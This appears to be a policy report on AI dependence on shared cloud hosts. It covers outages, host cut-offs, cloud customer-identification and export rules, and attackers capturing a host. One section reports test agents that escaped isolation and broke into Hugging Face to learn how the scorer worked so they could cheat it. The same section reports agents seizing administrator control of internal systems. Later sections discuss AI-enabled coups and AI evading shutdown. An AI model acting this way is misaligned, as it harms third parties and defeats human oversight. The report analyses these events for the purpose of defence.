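A firm that rents from two clouds can still depend on one company for something both need. Suppose each cloud is unavailable 1% of the time, independently, and staff reach every cloud through one sign-in service that is unavailable 0.1% of the time. With one cloud, the firm is offline about 1.1% of the time. A second cloud cuts this to 0.11%, but a third only cuts it to just over 0.1%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the sign-in service.

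The same problem can occur within one provider. Parametrix points out that many AWS services described as global rely on the Virginia region for sign-in and management. During the October outage, some customers could not sign in to manage machines in other regions, even though those machines were working. AWS's customer support site switched to another region as designed, but it still locked out legitimate customers because a system that supplied account information was returning incorrect data.

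Network services create another shared dependency. The Uptime Institute's *What the Azure outage revealed about internet fragility* (2025) explains that a service like Front Door carries traffic for many websites over one private network, when it might otherwise have travelled over several independent ones. A company could keep identical copies of its website at Amazon and Google, but if all its visitors came through Front Door or Cloudflare and that service failed, they couldn't reach either copy.

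Spare capacity is also expensive. Uber used to keep enough machines to run everything from one region if another failed, which left half its fleet idle. *Uber's Failover Architecture* (2026) reports that Uber needed the full capacity for fewer than 20 hours a year. Few companies would pay for spare AI chips they needed so rarely.

A backup works best if it has its own copy of the data, its own sign-in and network route, and machines that are already running. Some customers had some of these in October. Those who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Virginia arrived late. After the first phase of the outage, companies that had reserved a fixed number of machines also coped better than companies that launched new ones whenever demand rose.

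### Shared hosts and shared models

Firms that use different hosts can still fail together if they use the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a few models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one can spread to every application built on it. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for over 80% of the market, and three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking behind AI agents.

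A backup that protects against one kind of failure may be useless against the other:

| What goes wrong | Same model at another host | Different model at the same host |
|---|---|---|
| The host stops working | Helps | Does not help |
| The model has a serious flaw | Does not help | Helps, unless it has the same flaw |

In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, but withdrew the update a week later because the model had become sycophantic and sometimes reinforced users' delusions. This could have happened with every computer involved working perfectly. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) gives the example of a bank's credit model that answers every application on time while its decisions get steadily worse for a new group of customers. An outage is obvious within minutes, but a bank may not notice this kind of failure for months.

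Different models may also have similar flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence that separately developed models process information in similar ways, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says their training data overlap heavily. A trick that fools one model might therefore fool its backup. So far researchers have demonstrated such shared weaknesses mostly in tests, and Trout and colleagues know of none that has caused a major loss. They also say most application developers keep a backup model from another provider ready.

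The cause of an outage is not always clear afterward. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages, and their providers identified no common cause, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. The overlap could have been a coincidence, or it could have come from a shared dependency that nobody outside the companies knew about.

### What financial regulators require

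Financial regulators have gone further than most in treating cloud and AI companies as possible single points of failure. In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and two other regulators published joint rules for such suppliers in November 2024. In July 2026, Shelby wrote that commentators were still expecting the Treasury to designate major cloud and AI providers.

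The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to manage the risks from their technology suppliers, test their systems and report serious incidents. It also puts the most critical suppliers under direct oversight. Its definition of technology covers AI that supports a financial service, so a bank can't leave a model out of its plans just because the model is new.

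British financial firms must also decide how much disruption each important service can tolerate and show that they can stay within that limit. Shelby argues that many fallbacks would fail this test. A bank may plan for staff to take over from an AI system, but the plan will fail if those staff have left or forgotten how to do the work. Shelby wants firms to rehearse their fallbacks and add limits for wrong answers as well as for lost service.

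These rules prepare firms for accidents. They don't reduce the number of firms that rely on the same host, and DORA and the British regime cover only finance. But if a government considered a general halt, it could use the limits to estimate roughly how long banks could manage without AI. Few other industries have to produce anything similar.

Private arrangements put less pressure on cloud providers. *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks* (Coyer and Alafriz, 2025) reports that contracts and insurance give customers little relief after a widespread outage, and that small firms can rarely negotiate better terms with a company like AWS.

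### Would many small hosts be safer?

Large hosts may still be more reliable than the alternatives. A service that is down for 14.5 hours in a year is still available 99.8% of the time. A customer who left AWS because of the October outage would benefit only if the new host had less downtime, which a small company with two engineers on call might struggle to achieve. Trout and colleagues say that the major cloud companies have a proven record of low downtime and that model developers cannot yet claim the same.

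This is a good reason for an individual firm to stay with a large host. It is a weaker argument for society, because very large simultaneous losses are much less likely with many hosts, as in the comparison of five with fifty. If one hospital loses its software, ambulances can go to the next one, unless both use the same host.

That advantage shrinks if the small hosts all send their traffic through Cloudflare or buy the same security software. Regulators could get some of the benefit without breaking up the large hosts by requiring them to separate their regions properly. Microsoft has already started running a separate Front Door fleet for its own critical services, with day-old settings so that a bad change can't reach both fleets at once.

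## Cloud providers that cut off a customer, and rules that would make them check

When the US government forced two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, the cloud hosts withdrew them at Anthropic's request. Hosts have also cut off customers who wanted to stay. Amazon cut off the social network Parler in January 2021, and Microsoft cut off the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy in July 2025 and an Israeli military intelligence unit two months later. Each time, the host disabled one customer's services and left everyone else's running, but the customer could find at least some of what it needed elsewhere. The hosts also acted on information from outsiders, which suggests that a host might not notice a dangerous AI system without outside help.

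### Amazon and Parler

Parler was popular with supporters of President Donald Trump and did little to moderate their posts. It had rented machines from AWS since 2018 and claimed 15 million accounts. AWS said it had repeatedly complained to Parler about posts that encouraged violence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). After the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Twitter and Facebook banned Trump, and many new users joined Parler. Parler admitted it had a backlog of about 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence.

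On January 9, AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend its account just before midnight on January 10. Parler went offline that night and sued the next morning, arguing that its contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore the service, because the next clause let AWS suspend or end the contract immediately if Parler broke AWS's rules, and Parler didn't deny that it had. Those rules prohibit content that is "otherwise objectionable", so AWS could probably find a breach at almost any site with millions of users.

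Parler told the court that it could not function online without AWS and might go out of business. On January 21, the day of the ruling, it had only a bare-bones website that relied on a Russian-owned service, Rosenblatt (2021) reported in *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*. Parler had said it expected to be back by the end of the month. It also complained that Amazon's refusal had scared off other hosts, according to Public Citizen's *District Court Denies Request for Injunction Compelling Amazon to Host Parler*.

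### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

Nayara runs a large refinery in India, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. The European Union put Nayara under sanctions on July 18, 2025, mainly because of that stake, according to WorldECR (2025). Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara. Nayara's employees lost Outlook and Teams, and the company said it had received no warning, according to Profit's *Russia-backed Indian refiner sues Microsoft over suspended services* (2025). Nayara also said it could not reach its own data.

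Rediff (2025) dates Microsoft's suspension of services to Nayara Energy to Monday, July 28, while Particle News' *Microsoft Restores Services to Nayara Energy Ahead of Delhi High Court Hearing* puts it around July 22. The earlier date seems more likely, since the Delhi High Court was already acting on Nayara's petition on the 28th. Microsoft restored all services at 10 a.m. on July 30, before the hearing, so the interruption lasted between two and eight days. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reports that Nayara turned to Rediff, which provides email as well as news, for temporary communications.

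Nayara argued that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to apply European sanctions in India. No court decided whether Nayara was right. The Delhi court closed the case once Microsoft restored the services, and left Nayara free to return to court if they stopped again. Microsoft said it was discussing "service continuity" for Nayara with the EU, according to Metro Vaartha's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara ahead of HC hearing*.

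The refinery also cut production that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The sanctions would probably have caused both problems even if Microsoft had done nothing.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store huge numbers of intercepted phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review on August 15. The review found preliminary evidence supporting the reports, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft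 review* that the company had disabled a set of services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. Smith cited Microsoft's terms of service and said the company would not let its technology be used for mass surveillance of civilians.

Newspaper coverage gave the unit seven weeks' warning. The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first article, according to a Guardian report excerpted in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. If the report is right, the unit had already removed the recordings when Microsoft cut off its storage, though it still lost the AI services.

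### How much the cut-offs achieved

| | Parler | Nayara Energy | Unit 8200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Violent posts and the Capitol riot | EU sanctions | A newspaper investigation |
| What the host disabled | All AWS services | Email, Teams and other services | Some storage and AI services |
| Notice | Less than two days | None, according to Nayara | Unclear, but seven weeks of publicity |
| Host's ground | Breach of contract | EU sanctions | Breach of terms of service |
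| What the customer did | Had a minimal website within 11 days | Used Rediff until Microsoft restored service | Reportedly moved its data before the cut-off |

Microsoft's action against Unit 8200 was the most narrowly targeted, because it disabled particular subscriptions and left the ministry with others. Some critics thought it was too narrow, and Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) reports that the organization and other rights groups asked Microsoft to suspend any other business that contributed to abuses by Israeli government bodies.

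One host's refusal has little effect if other hosts will accept the customer. Rediff could supply Nayara with email because email needs little computing, and any company with enough disks can take a storage archive. A leading AI developer would have a much harder time moving, since few hosts have hundreds of thousands of chips to spare. But someone running a few dozen harmful agents on an open-weight model needs far fewer machines and could probably rent them elsewhere the same day. An unknown customer also doesn't have to tell a new host why it is moving, whereas Parler had trouble partly because every host had heard of it.

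### What a host can see of a customer's work

Microsoft said it investigated Unit 8200 without opening any of the ministry's files. It studied its own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, according to Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*. These records were enough to support a decision once journalists had told Microsoft where to look. The decision came almost six weeks after Microsoft announced the review, which would be very slow if the customer were an AI system doing harm.

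Hosts also collect technical data that could help them notice a problem sooner. Heim and colleagues interviewed cloud companies and read their privacy policies to find out what they record, and how easily a customer could disguise it:

| Type of information | Examples | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, bank card, internet address | Much of it |
| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Hardly at all |
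| Groups of machines | Electricity use, traffic between machines | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Single machines | How busy the chips and their memory are | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| The work itself | Code and data | The host normally cannot see it |

Billing data alone can rule out some activities. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. The customer can't have used more than about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the law required a report on every training run above 10²⁶ operations, the host would know that the customer had not done a reportable run on these machines.

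A host can look at patterns of use to tell training from inference. Training a leading model in 2024 kept tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate. The machines exchanged data with each other in characteristic ways but had little traffic with the internet. Inference should look different because it has to receive questions and send answers.

One group of researchers trained software to recognise such patterns, using records of more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. The software identified with 95% accuracy which of ten types of AI model was running. Heim and colleagues warn that real customers would be harder to classify, since researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves on a small range of hardware. Even 95% accuracy could be too low. Suppose a host runs 1,000 large jobs, ten of which break a rule, and its software is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would flag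 nine or ten of the rule-breakers and about 50 innocent jobs, so roughly five flags in six would be false. The host would need to ask the flagged customers what they were doing before it cut anyone off.

These methods measure a workload's size and type, so they still can't distinguish a hospital's scheduling agent from an agent that is hacking the hospital. A host could see that a customer had suddenly doubled its inference, which might mean it was running twice as many copies of an AI system, but ordinary business growth would look much the same.

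Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as highly feasible, but cutting off a particular dangerous model as currently impossible unless the host looks at the customer's code or data. Their ratings cover customers who rent machines and run their own software. On a service like Bedrock, the host runs the model itself and can remove one model while keeping the rest, as AWS did in June. A customer can avoid this kind of control by renting bare machines instead.

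Confidential computing might eventually narrow the gap. It uses protected areas of a chip to let a customer prove a fact about its work, such as which model it is running, without showing the host anything else. But if somebody used an approved model to commit a crime, the proof would be accurate and would not reveal the crime to the host.

### Four jobs for a host

Governments already use private companies to enforce rules. Banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and airlines check passengers' identities and can refuse to let them board. *Governing Through the Cloud* applies the same idea to AI and gives hosts four roles:

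- As securers, hosts protect models from theft and keep attackers out of the data centre.
- As record keepers, they store information about who used how much computing, so that investigators can trace an incident afterward.
- As verifiers, they check who a customer is and whether its activity matches what it told them or the government.
- As enforcers, they limit or refuse service to customers who break the rules.

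Heim and colleagues would reserve the closer checks for customers who use enough computing to build or run the most advanced models. Few customers use that much, and the cloud providers big enough to serve them are far fewer than the world's banks. The rules would also cover companies that use their own machines. Otherwise Google could avoid a check on Gemini, which it runs on its own machines.

Without cutting a customer off, a cloud provider could hold a job until a regulator has reviewed it, much as a bank delays a suspicious payment. Before giving a developer enough chips for a large training run, the provider could also require proof that the developer had notified the government.

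The verification role builds on earlier proposals for "know your customer" rules, the term banks use for identity checks. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed such rules for large-scale computing, and Microsoft proposed something similar. A name and a bank card don't reveal who is behind a shell company that rents the machines, so Heim and colleagues suggest using the stricter checks that banks apply to risky clients, including finding out who ultimately owns the company.

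A government that comes to regret a rental can have the host end it, which is much harder with chips already sold.

### The law in late 2026

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department issued its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, which would have required American cloud companies to run customer identification programs. Each company would have had to set out how it collects identifying information from customers, verifies the identity of foreign ones and stores the records. Companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models. The proposal followed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked. It does not appear to have become a final rule.

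A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could often rent one through the cloud, because Commerce considered cloud computing to be outside export law. That view, which also made the Fable 5 order harder to justify, dates from 2009, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Congress has been working on the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce require a licence for foreign access to controlled technology through a cloud service, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026).

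The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, but the Senate has not voted on it, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a version with sponsors from both parties, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

Without waiting for the Senate, Commerce's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, then issued an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. Under the rule, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that it knows will supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them.

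The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores roughly 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s, while the largest data centres have hundreds of thousands. The rule adds up data centres that work together as one system, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer across several sites. Operators already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

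The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or posts to show people. To apply the exemption, someone has to establish that a customer is using the chips to run a recommender system and not to train a language model. The host will therefore need at least some of the evidence that Heim and colleagues describe, or will have to take the customer's word.

Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Josh Gottheimer, one of its two sponsors, said it would give companies the "legal clarity" to do so, according to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). His remark suggests that some companies may currently hesitate to report customers they distrust.

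These measures focus on foreigners, and the November rule focuses on where a customer is based. An American company running a dangerous swarm of agents in Virginia would pass that test. Heim and colleagues wanted checks on domestic customers too, at least those using enough computing to build the most advanced models. The current rules could help a government identify who is renting the chips, but they give it no general way to tell which customers are running dangerous AI.

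### Privacy and moves to other hosts

Companies keep trade secrets and personal records in the cloud, and may not want their host to study what they do there. Even data about how busy a chip is can sometimes reveal something about the information it is processing. Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme covers a few very large companies, and that laws such as Europe's data protection regulation protect people more strictly than companies. Under their scheme, the host would also keep detailed records to itself unless a regulator had a legal reason to see them.

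This reply works well for huge training runs but less well for inference, where a dangerous operation might use only a few hundred chips. If regulators lower the threshold far enough to catch such an operation, they will also be watching hospitals, law firms and newspapers.

Evasion is the more serious problem. A customer can split its work among several hosts so that none sees enough to report, as criminals do with large bank deposits, or it can move to a country with looser rules. Heim and colleagues propose agreements between countries and common reporting standards, which would let regulators add up one customer's use across hosts. A shared list of customers to refuse would help, but only where the law requires hosts to follow it. For example, the EU's sanctions on Nayara did not stop Rediff from helping the company.

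The November rule is meant to solve this by covering American chips wherever they go, even when a foreign company builds them into its own product. Commerce has also threatened trade penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. This could work as long as foreign hosts need American chips. A host in China with Chinese chips has little reason to comply, and strict American rules would give other customers a reason to rent from it.

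### Private power over speech and trade

Parler went offline because one company, Amazon, cut it off. It could not claim that Amazon had violated its right to free speech, since the First Amendment restrains only governments. When Microsoft suspended services to Nayara, a refiner under EU sanctions, Nayara called this a "dangerous precedent for corporate overreach", as quoted in WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025). Microsoft, an American company, had at least briefly enforced European foreign policy on an Indian business that millions of people may rely on for fuel.

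But hosts have this power whether or not anyone regulates them, and a law could limit it by specifying which customers a host must refuse, what evidence it needs and how quickly a court must hear an appeal. If the government required a cut-off, the customer could also challenge the government, and might be able to raise the constitutional claim that was unavailable against Amazon. Nayara's experience suggests that a quick hearing matters. Microsoft restored service two days after the Delhi court took up the case, whereas Parler waited ten days for a ruling and lost.

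A law could also let officials quietly pressure hosts to cut off unpopular customers, which the hosts would then describe as a business decision. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the risk of government overreach. They also expect that foreign governments may become less willing to buy from American clouds, which would reduce both American sales and American control over hosting.

Hosts may have commercial motives too. Parler accused Amazon of cutting it off to help Twitter, a larger customer. The judge found no evidence of a deal between them, and Amazon did not yet host Twitter's main service. A similar suspicion would be harder to dismiss in AI, where Google and SpaceX rent machines to Anthropic and also compete with it. If either cut Anthropic off for being dangerous, it would gain from the decision, and outsiders would have trouble checking its reasons. A regulator could reduce that conflict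 of interest by making the decision itself and having the host only carry it out.

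## When someone else gains control of the host

Amazon and Microsoft decided for themselves to cut off Parler, Nayara and Unit 8200. Someone who took over a host, or stole the right credentials from it, could cut off customers without the company's agreement. That could be a foreign intelligence service, a faction inside the company or its government, or AI systems running on the host's machines.

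A shared host is more useful to an attacker than a private one. In the example of fifty firms, someone who steals one firm's administrator password controls one agent, while someone who captures host A's control plane can reach 25. Cen and colleagues point out that a supplier's behaviour affects everyone further down the chain, including organisations that deal with it only indirectly, so the attacker could harm firms it has never heard of. The attacker would also gain the chips, and could stop the customers' models and run its own on them.

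How much of this someone could do depends on which parts of the host they control. A host has many credentials, and most of them give access to only part of its system.

### One key and 22 organisations

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel drawn from government and industry, found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the hackers had used a single stolen key.

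When someone signs in to a cloud service, the host issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can make passes in other people's names. The hackers had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire in March 2021. Microsoft used to replace such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after a major outage linked to that process. A separate flaw made the consumer key work on organisations' mailboxes too, so the hackers could get into essentially any account on Microsoft's Exchange Online email service. They opened a tiny fraction, presumably because they were spies who wanted particular people's email and didn't want to attract attention.

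The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The State Department's security staff noticed unusual activity in its email systems on June 15. The next day, an alert the department had written went off several times, and the staff told Microsoft. The alert relied on detailed logs that Microsoft charged extra for, so a customer on a cheaper plan could not have set it up. Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or infected someone's device, and took ten days to discover the forged passes. It then investigated 46 theories about the theft of the key. By March 2024 it still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained it.

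By then Microsoft had replaced the key, changed its security leadership, started a company-wide security programme and stopped charging extra for the detailed logs. The Board was not reassured, because in January 2024 Microsoft had disclosed another break-in, in which a group that the US government links to Russian foreign intelligence reached its source code and internal systems. The Board recommended that every host replace its keys automatically and often, limit keys to individual customers, and accept only passes that it has a record of issuing. Each recommendation was already being followed by at least one major host.

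The known damage was to email. The security company Wiz concluded that the key would have worked on many more kinds of application than Microsoft first reported, but the Board did not find that the hackers had stopped or reconfigured anyone's machines. The theft is better evidence of how long an intruder can go unnoticed than of how much one could shut down.

### OpenAI's agents and the test scores

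In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It had turned off some safeguards for the test and meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet, but they got out. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers, gained administrator-level access to some of its systems and downloaded four private collections of code. On July 19, agents in two other test runs took control of some of OpenAI's own research computers, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

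Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent became a coordinator, and during its active periods it sent roughly a tenth of the assignments that agents gave one another.

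The agents' written reasoning shows that most of them attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many of the exercises were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to fail any agent that had cheated. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented that check, and the answers the agents already had would have passed.

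Hundreds of agents broke into another company to get a test score, acting on a mistaken belief about how to get one. An AI system can therefore capture a host without having power as a goal, or any use for most of what it captures.

METR's investigation was limited. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at July 7 to 13, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. The takeover of OpenAI's own computers was outside their scope, so the main public account of it comes from OpenAI itself. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, one reader objected strongly to this and asked why nobody was investigating agents that had become administrators of a whole cluster. There was also so much material that the researchers had to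 delegate much of the reading to AI, mostly to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Greenblatt's summary, that model had taken part in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

### Who noticed, and who could stop the agents

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about its agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that the intruder might have been its own agents until July 20, a week after the attack.

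Its staff had seen earlier signs. In late May, one team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. There were three more warnings over the next two months:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Agents in a hacking test were probing the research network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store | Took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing on July 7 |
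| July 19 | Unusual activity by accounts on the research network | Investigated, stopped the hacking tests and began rebuilding the affected systems |

OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any of these points. It owned the models and was running the test, and no customer depended on the result. On June 27 the staff on call had access to the switch but didn't think the situation justified using it.

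Once OpenAI decided to stop, it needed several steps to do so. It ended the hacking tests soon after investigating the July 19 alert. It reported that it shut down everything using the main model's family on July 23, stopped all training and inference related to the main model on July 25, and found and shut down one more version on July 29. OpenAI had full authority over its own experimental models, yet it needed ten days to find them all. One of the groups active on July 19 belonged to a different model and used material that earlier agents had left behind, so ending the earlier agents' runs had not removed the danger.

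OpenAI was best placed to stop the agents because they were running on its systems. Hugging Face could only expel them from its own systems and change its passwords. Some of OpenAI's research systems were in a public cloud, and the cloud company could presumably have suspended OpenAI's account, but it would have needed a reason, and OpenAI itself didn't yet see one. The agents had gained only a customer's powers in that cloud, so humans still controlled the cloud company's ability to cut off service.

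OpenAI is building tools that can stop every test of a given kind at once, and is working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds to an alert. On-call staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But staff misjudged the June 27 alert, which came two weeks before the breach, so the new rule about pausing may matter more than getting alerts sooner.

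### Shutting down, altering and refusing

Someone who took over a host's control plane could switch off all the AI systems running there, change what they do, or refuse to switch off systems that should be stopped.

Shutting off service to every customer would look like an accidental outage at first. Engineers could fix the outages of late 2025 because nobody was working against them. Whoever controlled the host could undo their repairs, delete the backups and lock them out. But a shutdown is the most visible way to use that control. The owners would know within minutes that something was wrong and could start taking the host back, if necessary by going to the building.

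Altering other people's systems is harder to notice than shutting them down. Where a host runs a model as a service, whoever gained control could change the model's instructions or replace it with another model, and a bank using the service would still get quick, plausible answers. The July agents came fairly close to this. They planted a doctored version of a trusted program in OpenAI's internal software store, where other jobs could have picked it up, although OpenAI found no evidence that any did. They also changed some private code at Hugging Face, but the change never reached a released product. The Microsoft hackers went unnoticed for weeks while they only read email, and someone who altered a few carefully chosen systems might go unnoticed for as long. Confidential computing would help because it lets a customer check which model is running, but it would not prevent a shutdown.

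If someone seizes the host and refuses to switch systems off, society loses the control that shared hosting was supposed to provide. A government could send the host's lawyers an order like the one of June 2026, but the people or programs operating the machines would ignore it. Christiano's story ends this way, with machines controlling the data centres. Officials could still cut the electricity from outside.

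Protecting against a false shutdown can make a real one easier to block. Suppose three officials at a host hold credentials for an emergency stop, and a captor has a 5% chance of obtaining each official's credentials, independently of the others. The captor can use any credentials it obtains to approve a stop or to withhold approval.

| Approvals needed for a stop | Chance a captor can order a false stop | Chance a captor can block a real one |
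|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 14% | 0.01% |
| Any two | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.01% | 14% |

Requiring two approvals out of three is a sensible compromise if both harms are about equally bad. But this works only if the machines reject fake approvals, and someone who gets deep enough into a system may be able to forge them. Microsoft's system accepted passes that Microsoft had never issued. At OpenAI, staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created for themselves.

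### Could a captured host help someone seize a country?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. People who seize power have always needed help from many others, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems can do the work of these people, that protection disappears.

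"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader alone. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that pass every test and later act against the government that bought them. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until nobody could resist them.

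This argument is mainly about the people who run AI developers and governments, but shared hosting strengthens it. As one remedy, Davidson and his co-authors propose that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one disloyal system can't control everything. If those suppliers all rent from the same host, whoever captures the host can stop or interfere with all of them. Exclusive access also gives a group more power when it controls more chips. If a country's capacity were split equally among five hosts, a group that captured one could run its own AI on a fifth of that capacity and deny it to everyone else. With fifty equal hosts, it would get 2%.

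Controlling a host would give a group only limited power. Developers build loyalties into a model during training, and a host that rents out bare machines normally can't see the model, let alone retrain it. The group would still need soldiers, police or armed machines that obeyed it. If the army runs its systems on its own computers, capturing a commercial host gives no direct control over them. Shutting off every customer might cause useful confusion for a day, but a group that wants to rule a country needs its hospitals and banks to work. It would gain more by keeping its own systems running in defiance of a court order while tampering with its opponents' systems.

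A captured host is therefore most dangerous when the people controlling it already have some armed force and capable AI that will obey them. Such people may well be in a government that can legally give hosts orders. They wouldn't need to break in, so better passwords would not stop them. The main defence would be courts, legislatures and employees who can refuse an order, but employees would provide less protection if hosts automated their own operations.

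### Are a few hosts easier to guard?

Size helps a host pay for good security but doesn't guarantee it. Defenders of large hosts can argue that five companies are easier to protect than fifty, because a big host can afford a large security team and a government can inspect five companies closely. The Board's findings partly support this. Google rebuilt its sign-in system after Chinese hackers broke into it in 2009, and Amazon and Oracle had protections against forged credentials that Microsoft lacked. But Microsoft fell behind even though it was as large and rich as the others.

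Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers the same question for AI developers and finds the implications for security unclear. A single merged project would have more resources, though governments could help several projects protect themselves. The merged project would have fewer systems to defend, but not necessarily fewer components that could fail, and it might provoke larger and earlier attacks. These points all apply to hosts too, and the last is probably stronger for them, since an attacker who takes over a host gains every customer's systems at once.

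Even if large hosts are much safer, the choice between large and small hosts depends on which harm people most want to prevent. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance a year of capturing each of five large hosts, but a 10% chance a year of capturing each of fifty small ones. The hosts in each group are the same size, and the attempts are independent.

| | Five large hosts | Fifty small hosts |
|---|---|---|
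| Average share of capacity captured in a year | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of capturing at least one host | 4.9% | 99.5% |
| Chance of capturing a fifth of capacity or more | 4.9% | 2.5% |

An AI system trying to avoid being switched off may need only one host, and it could almost certainly capture one of fifty poorly guarded ones. The few large hosts are much safer in this case. Someone trying to switch off much of the economy would gain little from one small host, so the fifty are safer even though each is ten times as easy to capture as a large one. That advantage disappears at about eleven times. The danger of altered systems falls between these two cases because it depends on whose systems the captured host runs. A small host that serves the election authorities could be more useful to an attacker than a large one that serves shops.

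The assumption of independence may make the small hosts look safer than they are, since many of them may run the same software. The July agents exploited previously unknown flaws in a commercial product, and a thousand agents could try such a flaw on every host in one afternoon.

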